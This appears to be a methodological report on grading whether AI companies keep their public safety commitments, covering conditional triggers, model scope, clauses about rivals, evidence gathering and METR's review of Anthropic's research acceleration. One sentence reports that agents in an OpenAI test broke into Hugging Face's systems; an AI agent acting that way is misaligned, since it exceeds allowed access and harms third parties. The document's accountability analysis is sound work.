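| 1 | The company, in a text agreed with a government | Seoul commitments | Score if testable |
| 2 | The company, in its safety framework | Meta's promise to stop development if it cannot reduce a critical risk | Score if testable |
| 3 | The company, in a post or announcement | OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research | Score if testable |
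| 4 | A named executive, on the record | Jensen Huang's "responsibly and safely" | Score if testable and made on the company's behalf; Huang's remark isn't testable |
| 5 | Another employee, or someone repeating what an employee said | A remark about how far Anthropic would push AI capabilities | Report but don't score |

Executives' statements are the hardest to classify. A chief executive can commit a company, but may also be giving a personal opinion or answering a question without much thought. A coder should require a recording or a direct quotation and check that the executive was describing what the company will do. If the company corrected the statement soon afterwards, the coder should include the correction in the entry.

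Where a journalist summarises a written policy, the coder should consult the policy itself. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* described Anthropic as pledging not to release AI systems above certain capability levels until it had developed robust enough safety measures. That is a fair summary for a magazine, but a grader needs to know which capability levels and which measures Anthropic meant.

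### Six statements from AI companies

In 2023, companies promised the White House that they would build tools or APIs for checking whether one of their own systems had made a given image or recording. (An API lets other software use a program.) This should count as a commitment because the companies made it themselves, the wording is firm, and a grader can look for the tool and try it. How well the tool has to work is a matter for grading. A company that makes no audio or images should not be graded on this commitment, since it concerns that kind of content.

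An evaluator who only wants to know which promises companies kept should leave "empowering trust and safety teams" unscored, because "empowering" doesn't specify what companies must do. The promise does have the highest authority, since companies made it in the same White House document. Wang and colleagues called this promise and its neighbours "exceptionally broad and difficult to judge", but they wanted to score the whole document and so had to invent a test. They gave Google and Inflection the point because both companies had built safety assessments into their preparations for launching a model and had authorised the teams to block malicious users. That reading is sensible, but another researcher could just as sensibly require a minimum budget or a veto over launches, and different companies would then pass.

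**The coder should accept Anthropic's plan to make further commitments and label it softly worded.** Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) that "in the near future" it planned to make "externally legible commitments" to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met. The plan also covered letting an independent organisation evaluate the capabilities and safety of Anthropic's models. These are two entries because Anthropic could do one without the other. The wording leaves unclear whether Anthropic planned to allow the evaluation or only to commit to allowing it, so the coder should choose one reading and record it.

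Because "the near future" isn't a date, an evaluator could decide beforehand that it means one year for every company that uses the phrase. Any commitments Anthropic then made, for instance in its safety framework, need separate entries, because a company can keep a promise to publish a rule and later break the rule.

**Anthropic's pledge to assume the worst should not count as a commitment.** In the same post, Anthropic wrote that it should "always act under the assumption" that advanced AI might be extremely hard or even impossible to make safe, unless it has sufficient evidence to the contrary. Although "always" is strong wording, an assumption is a state of mind, and very different conduct could be consistent with it. Anthropic could build a powerful model to study the danger, or refuse to build it because of the danger, and cite the same assumption either way. It also didn't state what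 evidence would be sufficient.

Anthropic also wrote that "we generally don't publish" research aimed at making AI systems more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress in that area. This statement narrowly fails to count as a commitment. Readers could reasonably expect the practice to continue, but the company was describing what it did at the time, and "generally" allows for an unknown number of exceptions. If Anthropic had written that it would not publish such research, a single paper could have shown that it broke its word.

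**The claim that Anthropic said it would not push the capability frontier does not count as a commitment.** The claim has circulated for years in several versions. ControlAI paraphrases it as Anthropic saying it would not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities. In the online forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a participant recalled an unnamed employee saying "something like" Anthropic wanted to stay near the front of the pack so that its research remained relevant, but not at the front, to avoid accelerating a race. The closest wording in Anthropic's own post is "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic gave that as its reason for not publishing certain research, and made no promise about how capable its models would be.

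The forum remark therefore comes from someone with no evident authority to bind the company, and the person who relayed it was not sure of the wording. Its content is also hard to test. Perrigo wrote that Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024, was "by some measures" the most capable AI system available to the public. Whether that put Anthropic in the lead depends on which measures are used.

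People may still have had good reason to expect restraint. Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for further safety testing, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. According to Perrigo, many people concerned with AI safety saw Anthropic's decision as a sign that it put safety ahead of money and acclaim. But holding back one model is not a promise to hold back the next. People who spoke with the company's leaders in those years have since disagreed about whether they heard a commitment or a description of the strategy at the time. A private assurance can matter a great deal to an investor or employee who relied on it, but evaluators shouldn't use a list of public commitments to settle what someone said in private. If they found a public statement in which an executive made the promise in specific terms, they would move the entry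 to the scored list.

### What a narrow definition leaves out

Four of the six statements do not meet the definition, though many readers would probably have called some of them promises. Müller's research suggests that this is a general problem with the definition. Nine pledge researchers had coded 138 sentences from the 2008 manifesto of Canada's Conservative Party, and Müller gave the same sentences to 90 online workers. The workers received detailed instructions with examples, had to pass a test before starting, and had to keep answering at least 80% of the hidden check questions correctly. Each sentence received at least 20 judgements.

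The workers counted almost twice as many pledges as the experts did. For 48% of the sentences, the share of workers who saw a pledge was more than 20 percentage points higher than the share of experts who did. The reverse was true for only three sentences. The experts also disagreed among themselves.

The two groups disagreed about the Conservatives' statement that they would "take steps to help celebrate Canadian history and identity". Only one of the nine experts called this a pledge, while 95% of the workers did. The results were almost the same for the party's promise to respect the jurisdiction of the provinces and territories. By contrast, eight experts but only 57% of the workers saw a pledge in the statement that at least a quarter of the broadcasting regulator's commissioners would be French speakers. That statement contains a number anyone can check, but it doesn't begin with "we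 will".

Müller also asked the workers to rate how precise each pledge was, from 1 to 10. The gap between the groups persisted until he discarded every statement with an average rating of 7 or below. This suggests that many workers barely considered whether a promise was testable, even though they had been instructed to.

The study covers only part of one manifesto, and Müller points out that the workers don't represent voters. People without instructions might well apply an even broader definition, though nobody can tell from this experiment. Müller suggests that the difference could help explain why so many citizens think politicians break their promises, even though researchers find that they keep most of them. That is plausible, since a voter who remembers a party's vaguest and most ambitious promises is judging different promises from those in the researchers' data.

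The same could easily happen with AI companies. Suppose a company promises to publish a yearly report and does so, and its chief executive also tells the public every month that the company puts safety first. A narrow list would count only the promise to publish the report and give the company a perfect score. Most people would remember the assurances about safety, and they might feel misled by that score if the company then rushed out a model. Scoring only testable statements also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a vague promise can never lower the score.

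Lowering the standard would not solve this, because coders would then score statements such as "we put safety first", and the grades would depend mostly on what each coder thought of the company. A better solution is to publish, next to the scored list, a second list of vague assurances that sounded like promises but failed the test. Each entry would give the date, the speaker and the reason the coder rejected the statement. The list would include the pledge to empower trust and safety teams and, marked as second-hand, the remark about the front of the pack.

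The list of vague assurances should not include comparisons with later conduct, or it would become a catalogue of inconsistencies. Readers can still learn something important from the counts before they see any grades, for example that one company made 30 testable commitments and 10 vague assurances, while another made five commitments and 40 assurances. They should treat the counts with some caution, since a company whose executives give more interviews will collect more assurances.

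Companies could also shorten the list of vague assurances themselves. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment specify its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that the company had met it. An evaluator could send each company its vague assurances and ask for those two details. If a company replied publicly that empowering its trust and safety team meant giving the team power to delay a launch, that reply would count as a new, testable commitment from the day the company made it.

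## Recording conditions, exceptions and scope

Many of AI companies' most important commitments depend on an event that may never happen, allow exceptions, or cover only certain models. A coder who leaves out these details can mark a company down for something it never promised, or credit it for keeping a promise it never had to act on.

### If, then, by, unless

A coder can write almost any commitment in the same form: if trigger T occurs, the company will take action A by date D, unless exception E applies.

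For example, OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), promises that if a model reaches the "High" capability threshold (T), OpenAI will put in place safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm (A) before deploying it (D). The framework makes an exception if a rival has released a similarly dangerous model with weaker safeguards and OpenAI meets several further conditions (E).

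As this example shows, the date can be an event rather than a calendar day. Some parts can also be empty. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had an action and a deadline, but no trigger.

| Trigger T | Exception E | Date D | Action A | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not occurred | Any | Any | Any | Not triggered |
| Has occurred | Applies | Any | Not taken | Not triggered (exception used) |
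| Has occurred | Does not apply | Still to come | Not yet taken | Not yet due |
| Has occurred | Does not apply | Has passed | Taken in full | Kept |
| Has occurred | Does not apply | Has passed | Taken in part | Partly kept |
| Has occurred | Does not apply | Has passed | Not taken | Not kept |
| Evidence does not settle T, E or A | | Has passed | | Cannot be verified |

An exception has the same effect as an extra condition on the trigger, because the company is obliged to act only if T occurs and E does not apply. The second row therefore has the same label as the first. The note in brackets still matters because readers will want to know how often a company used its exceptions.

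### Why an untriggered commitment is neither kept nor broken

Suppose someone borrows a car, promises to pay for any damage, and returns it undamaged. They haven't broken the promise, but they haven't shown that they would have paid either.

A commitment of the form "if T, then A" should count as neither kept nor broken if T has not happened, because the grade is supposed to describe what the company did when it had to act. This differs from formal logic, where the statement is true whenever T is false. Suppose a company has made ten commitments, six of which have not been triggered, and has kept two of the other four. It has kept half of the commitments that applied. Counting the six untriggered commitments as kept would raise the figure to 80%, and counting them as broken would lower it to 20%. Counting them as kept would also reward companies for making promises about capabilities that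 their models are far from having.

Pledge research is less helpful on conditional pledges than elsewhere, because its practitioners do not seem to have published a common rule for them. The usual three grades (fully, partially or not fulfilled) do not cover a pledge whose condition never arose. When Naurin and colleagues study the "conditions under which governments fulfill" their promises, they mean the circumstances of government, not conditions that a party wrote into the pledge.

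If a party promised to cut a tax once the budget was in surplus, and no surplus came, a researcher who checked only whether the tax had fallen would record the pledge as unfulfilled. That might not distort the results much if most election pledges are unconditional. But conditional commitments are central to AI companies' safety frameworks, so evaluators need the extra label for commitments whose conditions have not been met.

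### Points for commitments that did not apply

Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House commitment to watermarking, which means marking AI-generated images or audio so that people can identify them. The commitment covers only images and audio that a company's own public systems generate, so a company whose systems produce neither has nothing to watermark. The researchers gave such companies full marks, reasoning that they satisfied the indicators "vacuously".

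Companies averaged 92.2% on this commitment, the highest average for any of the eight commitments. But only eight of the 16 companies had audio or image models, so the other eight could not have failed. The eight with such models averaged 83.9%. (The researchers' table of scores gives 84.4%, with six companies at 100%, Stability AI at 75% and Apple at zero.)

Even 83.9% is higher than the average for any other commitment, so companies still did comparatively well on watermarking. The effect on individual companies can be larger. Watermarking accounted for four of the 30 indicators. Anthropic, whose models did not generate images or audio at the time, scored 24 out of 30 (80%), while Google, whose models did, scored 23 (77%). Without the four watermarking indicators, Anthropic scores 20 out of 26, also 77%, and its lead over Google almost disappears. Cohere, another developer of text models,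 falls from 43% to 35%.

Dropping all four indicators for companies that don't make image generators, such as Anthropic, is slightly too generous. Under the fourth, signatories pledged to work with industry peers and standards bodies on a technical framework that helps users recognise AI-generated content, which a company can do without generating images itself. The fairest treatment is to label the other three "not triggered" and still ask what the company did about the fourth.

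Another condition in the watermarking promise is that the mechanisms have to cover systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed". Read on its own, this would let a company avoid watermarking forever by never developing the tool. The coder should therefore make separate entries for developing the tool and for using it on later systems. The company controls when the second entry applies, but a company with image models still has to develop the tool.

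Some of these difficulties arose because the White House asked very different companies to sign the same text. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to particular companies or to their role in the supply chain. They cite the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, under which Meta and Microsoft have different obligations because they run different platforms.

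### Which models a commitment covers

A commitment's scope is a condition about which models it covers, rather than about events. The companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 made promises about models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new model had to surpass to be covered. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

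The same release can fall under one text and outside the other. Suppose the best released model in the world scores 80 for overall ability, a company's own best scores 60, and the company releases a new model that scores 70. Under the September text, the company has to publish a report on the new model because it beats the company's previous best. Under the July text it doesn't, because the model is still behind the frontier. Releasing such a model without a report would therefore break the commitment Nvidia signed in September but not the one Meta signed in July.

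The reverse can also happen, because the September comparison was with the best model a company had "produced", whether or not it had released it. If a company kept its strongest model to itself and released a weaker one that still beat everything on the market, that release would be within the July scope but outside the September one.

The word "current" is harder to interpret because it could refer to the date of signing or the date of each release. If it means the date of signing, the July text covers almost every major model released in 2026, since a model only has to be more powerful than GPT-4 and the other models of that time. If it means the date of each release, the text covers only models that take the overall lead, and a company that always comes second never has to do anything. The list of named models favours the first reading. So does the companies' stated intention that the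 commitments would last until regulation replaced them, which would mean little for a company that never took the lead. An evaluator should still publish the results under both readings if the choice changes a company's grade.

Neither text defines "overall more powerful", and a model can be better than its rivals at programming and worse at everything else. Wang and colleagues largely avoided these questions by scoring each company's flagship model, though they acknowledged that the commitments might also cover other models. That is a reasonable shortcut for comparing 16 companies, but anyone who accuses a company of breaking a commitment with a particular release has to show that the commitment covered that release.

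Scope can also vary within a document. The White House promise on red-teaming covers "all major public releases of new models within scope", but the promise to join a forum for sharing safety standards does not depend on any release. The coder should record the scope for each entry rather than once for the whole document.

### A capability threshold

The most common trigger in safety frameworks is a dangerous capability, and one such trigger occurred in 2026. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold above its "High" one. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI then has to "halt further development" until it has specified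 safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the test results and makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

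Outsiders learned about the trigger because OpenAI disclosed it. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. The evidence included a perfect score on a test of developing attacks from known flaws. In another test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

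An announcement like this is good evidence that a trigger has occurred, because it gives the company extra duties, but silence is much weaker evidence that no trigger has occurred. OpenAI promised to publish its capability evaluations for major deployments, which helps coders check released models but not models it only uses internally. A coder who records "not triggered" should therefore note who the source is. If the company has not said anything and nobody else has tested the model, "cannot be verified" is more accurate.

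Sometimes outsiders do not know the precise threshold that triggers a commitment. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic kept a list of specific capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that would call for stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations. The public therefore could not check whether the threshold had been reached, though those organisations might have been able to.

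The Astra case also shows why the date of a trigger matters. OpenAI had set out three duties that begin at different points:

- When a model appears likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI starts work on safeguards.
- When a model has reached the Critical level, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, OpenAI applies additional safeguards during development.
- When a model has reached the Critical level, OpenAI halts development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

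OpenAI says that by 1 September it had reached its conclusion about Astra and believed its safeguards were sufficient. The duty to halt may therefore never have had any practical effect. A grader who dated the trigger to 7 August would have to ask whether OpenAI stopped developing Astra until it had specified the new standard. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused and its largest planned training run was on hold, but that some Astra training met its new security requirements. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but it linked that pause to a separate incident, in which agents in one of its tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

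The wording of the framework supports the later date, because "cannot rule out" does not mean "has reached". But using that date lets a company choose when its duty begins by choosing when to reach its conclusion. The coder should make a separate entry for each of the three duties and record both dates.

### Clauses about rivals

Some commitments also depend on what other companies do, sometimes through the threshold itself. Meta's framework, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, defines thresholds by how far an AI model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable it, and the trigger might never occur. By contrast, OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative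 AI, so a rival's release can't change their thresholds. The coder should record the baseline along with the threshold.

More often, a clause about rivals affects the safeguards a company must apply after a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's framework once contained such a clause, and OpenAI and Google have published quite different versions.

A serious argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards on one more model may not protect anyone if a dangerous capability is already widely available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models with public weights, arguing that a release adds very little risk if it only repeats cheap, accessible capabilities. But it reports that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what is already available. Outsiders will therefore often lack the evidence to check a company's claim about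 its rivals.

Under OpenAI's clause, the company "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI first has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It also has to assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's blog post announcing the clause, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), does not mention the duty to share information, so a coder working only from the post would miss it.

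OpenAI decides whether a rival's release qualifies under the exception, and doesn't have to lower its own safeguards if one does. An outsider can see that a rival has released a model and can test some of its safeguards, but needs specialised tests to tell whether the model has reached OpenAI's thresholds. The exception also requires OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that it is lowering its requirements, which is much easier to check. Until OpenAI does so, a grader can hold it to the full commitment, whatever its rivals have done.

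However, OpenAI may also be able to take rivals into account without formally adjusting its requirements or announcing anything. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards, so OpenAI could perhaps accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasoning for decisions on major deployments, and the coder should check that reasoning for comparisons with other companies' models.

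Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes rivals' models a factor in ordinary release decisions. Once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as giving attackers substantial help with cyberattacks, Google can release it if the remaining risk is "acceptable". That judgment depends partly on what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. Google reasons that the risk added by its own release "is likely low" if similarly capable models have few protections. Google can also accept less than its recommended level of security for model weights if its measures "match or exceed" those applied to similar models.

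An unnamed "governance function" within Google makes the decision to release. In Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI criticises the framework for not specifying who is responsible for which decisions or who can block a deployment.

Google takes on far fewer duties than OpenAI when it relies on a rival's conduct. Google's framework does not require it to tell the public that it has done so, or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google aims only to share information with governments, and only if a model that has reached a critical threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Outsiders can compare some of the safeguards on Google's models with those on its rivals' models, but they would probably not learn whether the rivals' safeguards had influenced Google's decision.

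### Why conditions do not excuse everything

A critic could object that reading conditions this carefully will always let a company find one that excuses it, so no promise will ever count as broken.

The coder should accept only conditions that were in the commitment's text when the company had to act. OpenAI published its current clause on rivals on 15 April 2025, so it cannot use that clause to excuse an earlier release. If a company had no such clause and says that competition forced it to drop a safeguard, its explanation may be worth considering, but the safeguard was still part of the commitment.

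It must also be possible for evidence to show that the condition was met. Meta's "commercially practicable" condition on its security measures fails this test. Unless Meta specifies what cost would be too high, even someone with full access to its accounts could not tell whether a measure was practicable. The commitment is therefore untestable and belongs on the list of vague assurances, which cannot be rated "kept".

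A commitment stays on the scored list if the developer can tell whether its condition has been met, even when outsiders cannot. For example, a commitment may depend on test results that could show OpenAI how capable Astra was before the company published anything about it.

Google's promise on security is only partly testable. Google can keep it by giving a model the recommended level of security, or it can "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". The second option sets no minimum, so nobody could show that Google's security was too weak to satisfy it. Evidence could show whether Google made the assessment, so the coder should record only that. A company that adds exceptions like this one gets less credit for its promises, because fewer of them remain testable.

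## Gathering evidence of what a company did

Once evaluators know what a company promised, and on what conditions, they have to find out what it did. Most of the evidence comes from the company itself, and for many commitments there is hardly any. How evaluators handle these two problems can greatly change a company's results.

### The order of work

The same five steps work for every commitment:

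1. Save the dated text of the commitment and of every later version.
2. Collect the company's own documents about what it did.
3. Add outside evidence, such as press reports, court records and other researchers' tests.
4. Show the company the evidence and ask for a reply.
5. If the question is still open, write down what would have settled it.

The first step matters because companies change the details of their commitments. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety framework since the previous report. Someone who judged Anthropic's conduct in the spring by the August threshold would be applying a rule that didn't exist at the time.

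Wang and colleagues noticed that companies often take documents off their websites or bury important ones several layers deep. Evaluators should therefore save copies of these documents and record where they looked, when, and with what search terms. For each indicator, Wang and colleagues used an automated search to find what a company had done "that might fit under" it. That suited their study, which gave credit for any step in the right direction, but a grader also needs a second search for conduct that goes against the commitment.

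The last step, naming the evidence needed, is easy to skip. If a company promised to restrict access to its model weights, the records of who had access and who approved it would probably show whether it kept that promise. When an evaluator names those records, the company knows what it could disclose and a future auditor knows what to ask for.

### What each kind of evidence gets wrong

Wang and colleagues used only what companies publish. This method lets companies control their own scores, and it fails a company that kept a promise but published nothing about it. For example, the study's indicator on sharing information with governments required the information to be non-public but the evidence of sharing to be public. A company that briefed officials in confidence without announcing it would have scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point, because both had announced agreements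 giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The rule also makes one of the study's main findings hard to interpret. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Members may behave better, or they may just be better at documenting what they do, since the forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments.

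Press reports and leaks can reveal what a company would rather hide, but journalists don't watch every company equally closely. If two companies each secretly break four commitments, and reporters uncover two of the breaches at the famous company and none at the obscure one, the famous company will look worse even though both broke the same number. Evaluators can still use a well-documented leak to grade the commitment it concerns, but they shouldn't assume a company kept its commitments just because nobody has written about it.

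Asking companies directly can reveal information that neither they nor the press have made public. But companies can choose what to include in their answers, and those with the most to hide may not answer at all.

### What companies told the Brennan Center

In December 2024, Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked companies what they had done to meet the 2023 White House commitments and the accord on AI and elections that companies had signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. Ahmed asked for specific actions and links, preferably arranged by numbered commitment, and said the center would base its evaluation on the companies' written responses.

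The replies varied a lot:

- ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, replied the same day with a link to an update on its preparations for elections.
- Arm, a chip designer, sent one paragraph on the day of the deadline, about its work on tracing the origin of digital content.
- Google replied a day late and went through the White House commitments by number.
- Amazon replied 12 days late, in general terms.

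Arm first had to ask when the deadline was, because the request gave it as "Monday, January 16th" and 16 January 2025 was a Thursday.

The most useful answers concerned products that outsiders can examine. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, wrote that the company embeds invisible watermarks in the output of its image and video models, a claim researchers could test. On security, she described how Amazon encrypts its customers' data but did not mention protecting model weights, which Amazon had promised the White House it would do.

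Google addressed model weights by describing its general security framework and an industry coalition it had helped launch, but it didn't say who could access the weights or how it guarded against insiders. It listed its signing of the Seoul commitments under the commitment to share information, but signing was a new promise and little evidence of whether Google had kept the old one.

The question was part of the problem, because a company asked what it has done to "align with" its commitments will naturally list its achievements. Narrower questions would be harder to answer with publicity. For example, an evaluator could ask whether access to model weights is limited to staff whose jobs require it, when that limit took effect, and whether anyone outside the company has checked.

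Companies should also get a right of reply before publication. The evaluator should send each company the exact wording of the commitment, the evidence and the provisional grade, and give every company the same amount of time to respond, perhaps four weeks. A reply should change the grade only if it corrects a mistake or adds evidence, but the evaluator should publish every reply. This would catch simple errors, such as when the Midas Project launched its tracker without finding xAI's policy. If a company doesn't reply, the evaluator should record that, but not treat it as an admission that the company broke the commitment.

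### When evidence is missing

The hardest choice is whether missing evidence should count against the company.

There is a good case for counting a company's silence against it. A company gains trust by making a public promise, and it holds the records that would show whether it kept that promise. Producing some of them is usually easy. If silence never counted, a company could sign every commitment, do nothing and never receive a bad grade. Wang and colleagues thought it appropriate to judge companies by their disclosures because the commitments were so prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency.

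Some secrecy is legitimate. A company may not be allowed to reveal what it has told a government, and describing its security in detail could help thieves. Most of the White House commitments also didn't require companies to publish anything.

How much an evaluator can infer from a company's silence depends on how likely the company would be to publish evidence if it had kept the commitment. Suppose 100 companies promise to restrict access to their model weights, 50 do so, and 15 of those publish evidence. The other 85 are silent, but 35 of them kept the promise. An evaluator who marked every silent company "not kept" would be wrong in 41% of those cases.

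Now suppose the same 100 companies promise to publish a report, and again 50 do. If the evaluator overlooks two of the reports, 52 companies will appear to have broken the promise, and 50 of them did. Asking the companies would probably correct both mistakes.

The fairest rule is therefore that "not kept" requires positive evidence that the company did not do what it promised. The exception is a promise to disclose something, because failing to find the disclosure after a thorough search is itself evidence that the company broke the promise. "Kept" requires positive evidence too. For a commitment that applied and has fallen due, the rule works like this:

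| What the company promised | What the evaluator found | Grade or label |
|---|---|---|
| To publish something | Nothing, after a thorough search and a question to the company | Not kept |
| To do something internally | Nothing, or only a general assurance | Cannot be verified |
| To do something internally | A specific account from the company that nothing contradicts | Kept, marked as resting on the company's word |
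| To do something internally | A document, test or admission showing that the company did not do it | Not kept |

A company's specific account of what it did can count as evidence because an employee or auditor can expose it if it is false, which is much harder to do with an assurance that the company takes security seriously. Grades that rest on the company's word are marked so that sceptical readers can set them aside.

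A more serious problem is that the rule rewards secrecy to some extent, since a company that hides a failure gets "cannot be verified" instead of "not kept". Evaluators can reduce this advantage by reporting how many of each company's commitments they couldn't verify, and by criticising poor disclosure separately. Governments can do more when they negotiate the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that companies publish a report on what they did for each commitment six months after signing. If a company had promised such a report, failing to publish it would count against the company.

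Graders can sometimes assess a commitment to brief governments even when the briefings are secret, because an agency may be able to confirm that a company briefed it without revealing what the company said.

### METR's look inside Anthropic

Companies sometimes let outsiders examine their internal records. In 2026 Anthropic did this for METR, which wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

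According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, one trigger in Anthropic's safety framework is AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve, whether Anthropic has observed the doubling or only expects it. Outsiders can't easily tell from released models whether this threshold has been met. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump in capability followed by progress at the old rate could explain the public models alone, but not the public and internal models together.

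METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, though it could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

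Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the assumptions, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

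Even if the overall pace doubled, Anthropic might not have reached its threshold. If AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. A grader would need to know whether the threshold counts only AI's contribution, and which earlier period Anthropic uses for comparison.

Readers also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the researchers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

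METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they are relying on METR's judgement, although they can't repeat the analysis.

The access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement may have been Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the estimate was to a doubling.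 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's statements changed quickly after that. In an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where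 Anthropic expects its research to go.

A coder should record the trigger as having occurred by 10 November, when Anthropic said so. A company has little reason to invent a determination that may give it extra duties, and US law makes it liable to investors for false statements in a prospectus. Whether the trigger occurred earlier is less clear. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold "has already been crossed". In its formal review, METR called this only "plausible". The coder should therefore write "cannot be verified" for the period from mid-July to 10 November. Someone relying on the public August report alone would probably have written "not triggered".

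A company is being cautious when it declares a threshold met because it expects to reach it, since safeguards can then start before the danger arrives. But this also makes the trigger harder for outsiders to check, because a company could avoid its duties by forecasting slower progress. Reviewers with inside access can examine the forecasts, and METR received some for a future model.

### How independent the reviewers are

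METR does not accept payment for its assessments. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations, although the companies it works with give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR still depends on the companies' goodwill for any access.

The terms of METR's work with Anthropic have varied. For its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It also reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR kept control of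 its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact non-public information.

Evaluators should give more weight to a review if the reviewer controlled publication, because readers can't see the reviews that a company blocked. Still, a company's right to edit or veto a review doesn't prove that it used that right to hide criticism. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to, among other things, the small sample and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited.

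Assessors should also check whether the reviewer evaluated the redactions. METR (2026) did so in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence and that the reviewers did not consider whether withholding it was right.

### Compliance reviews and audits

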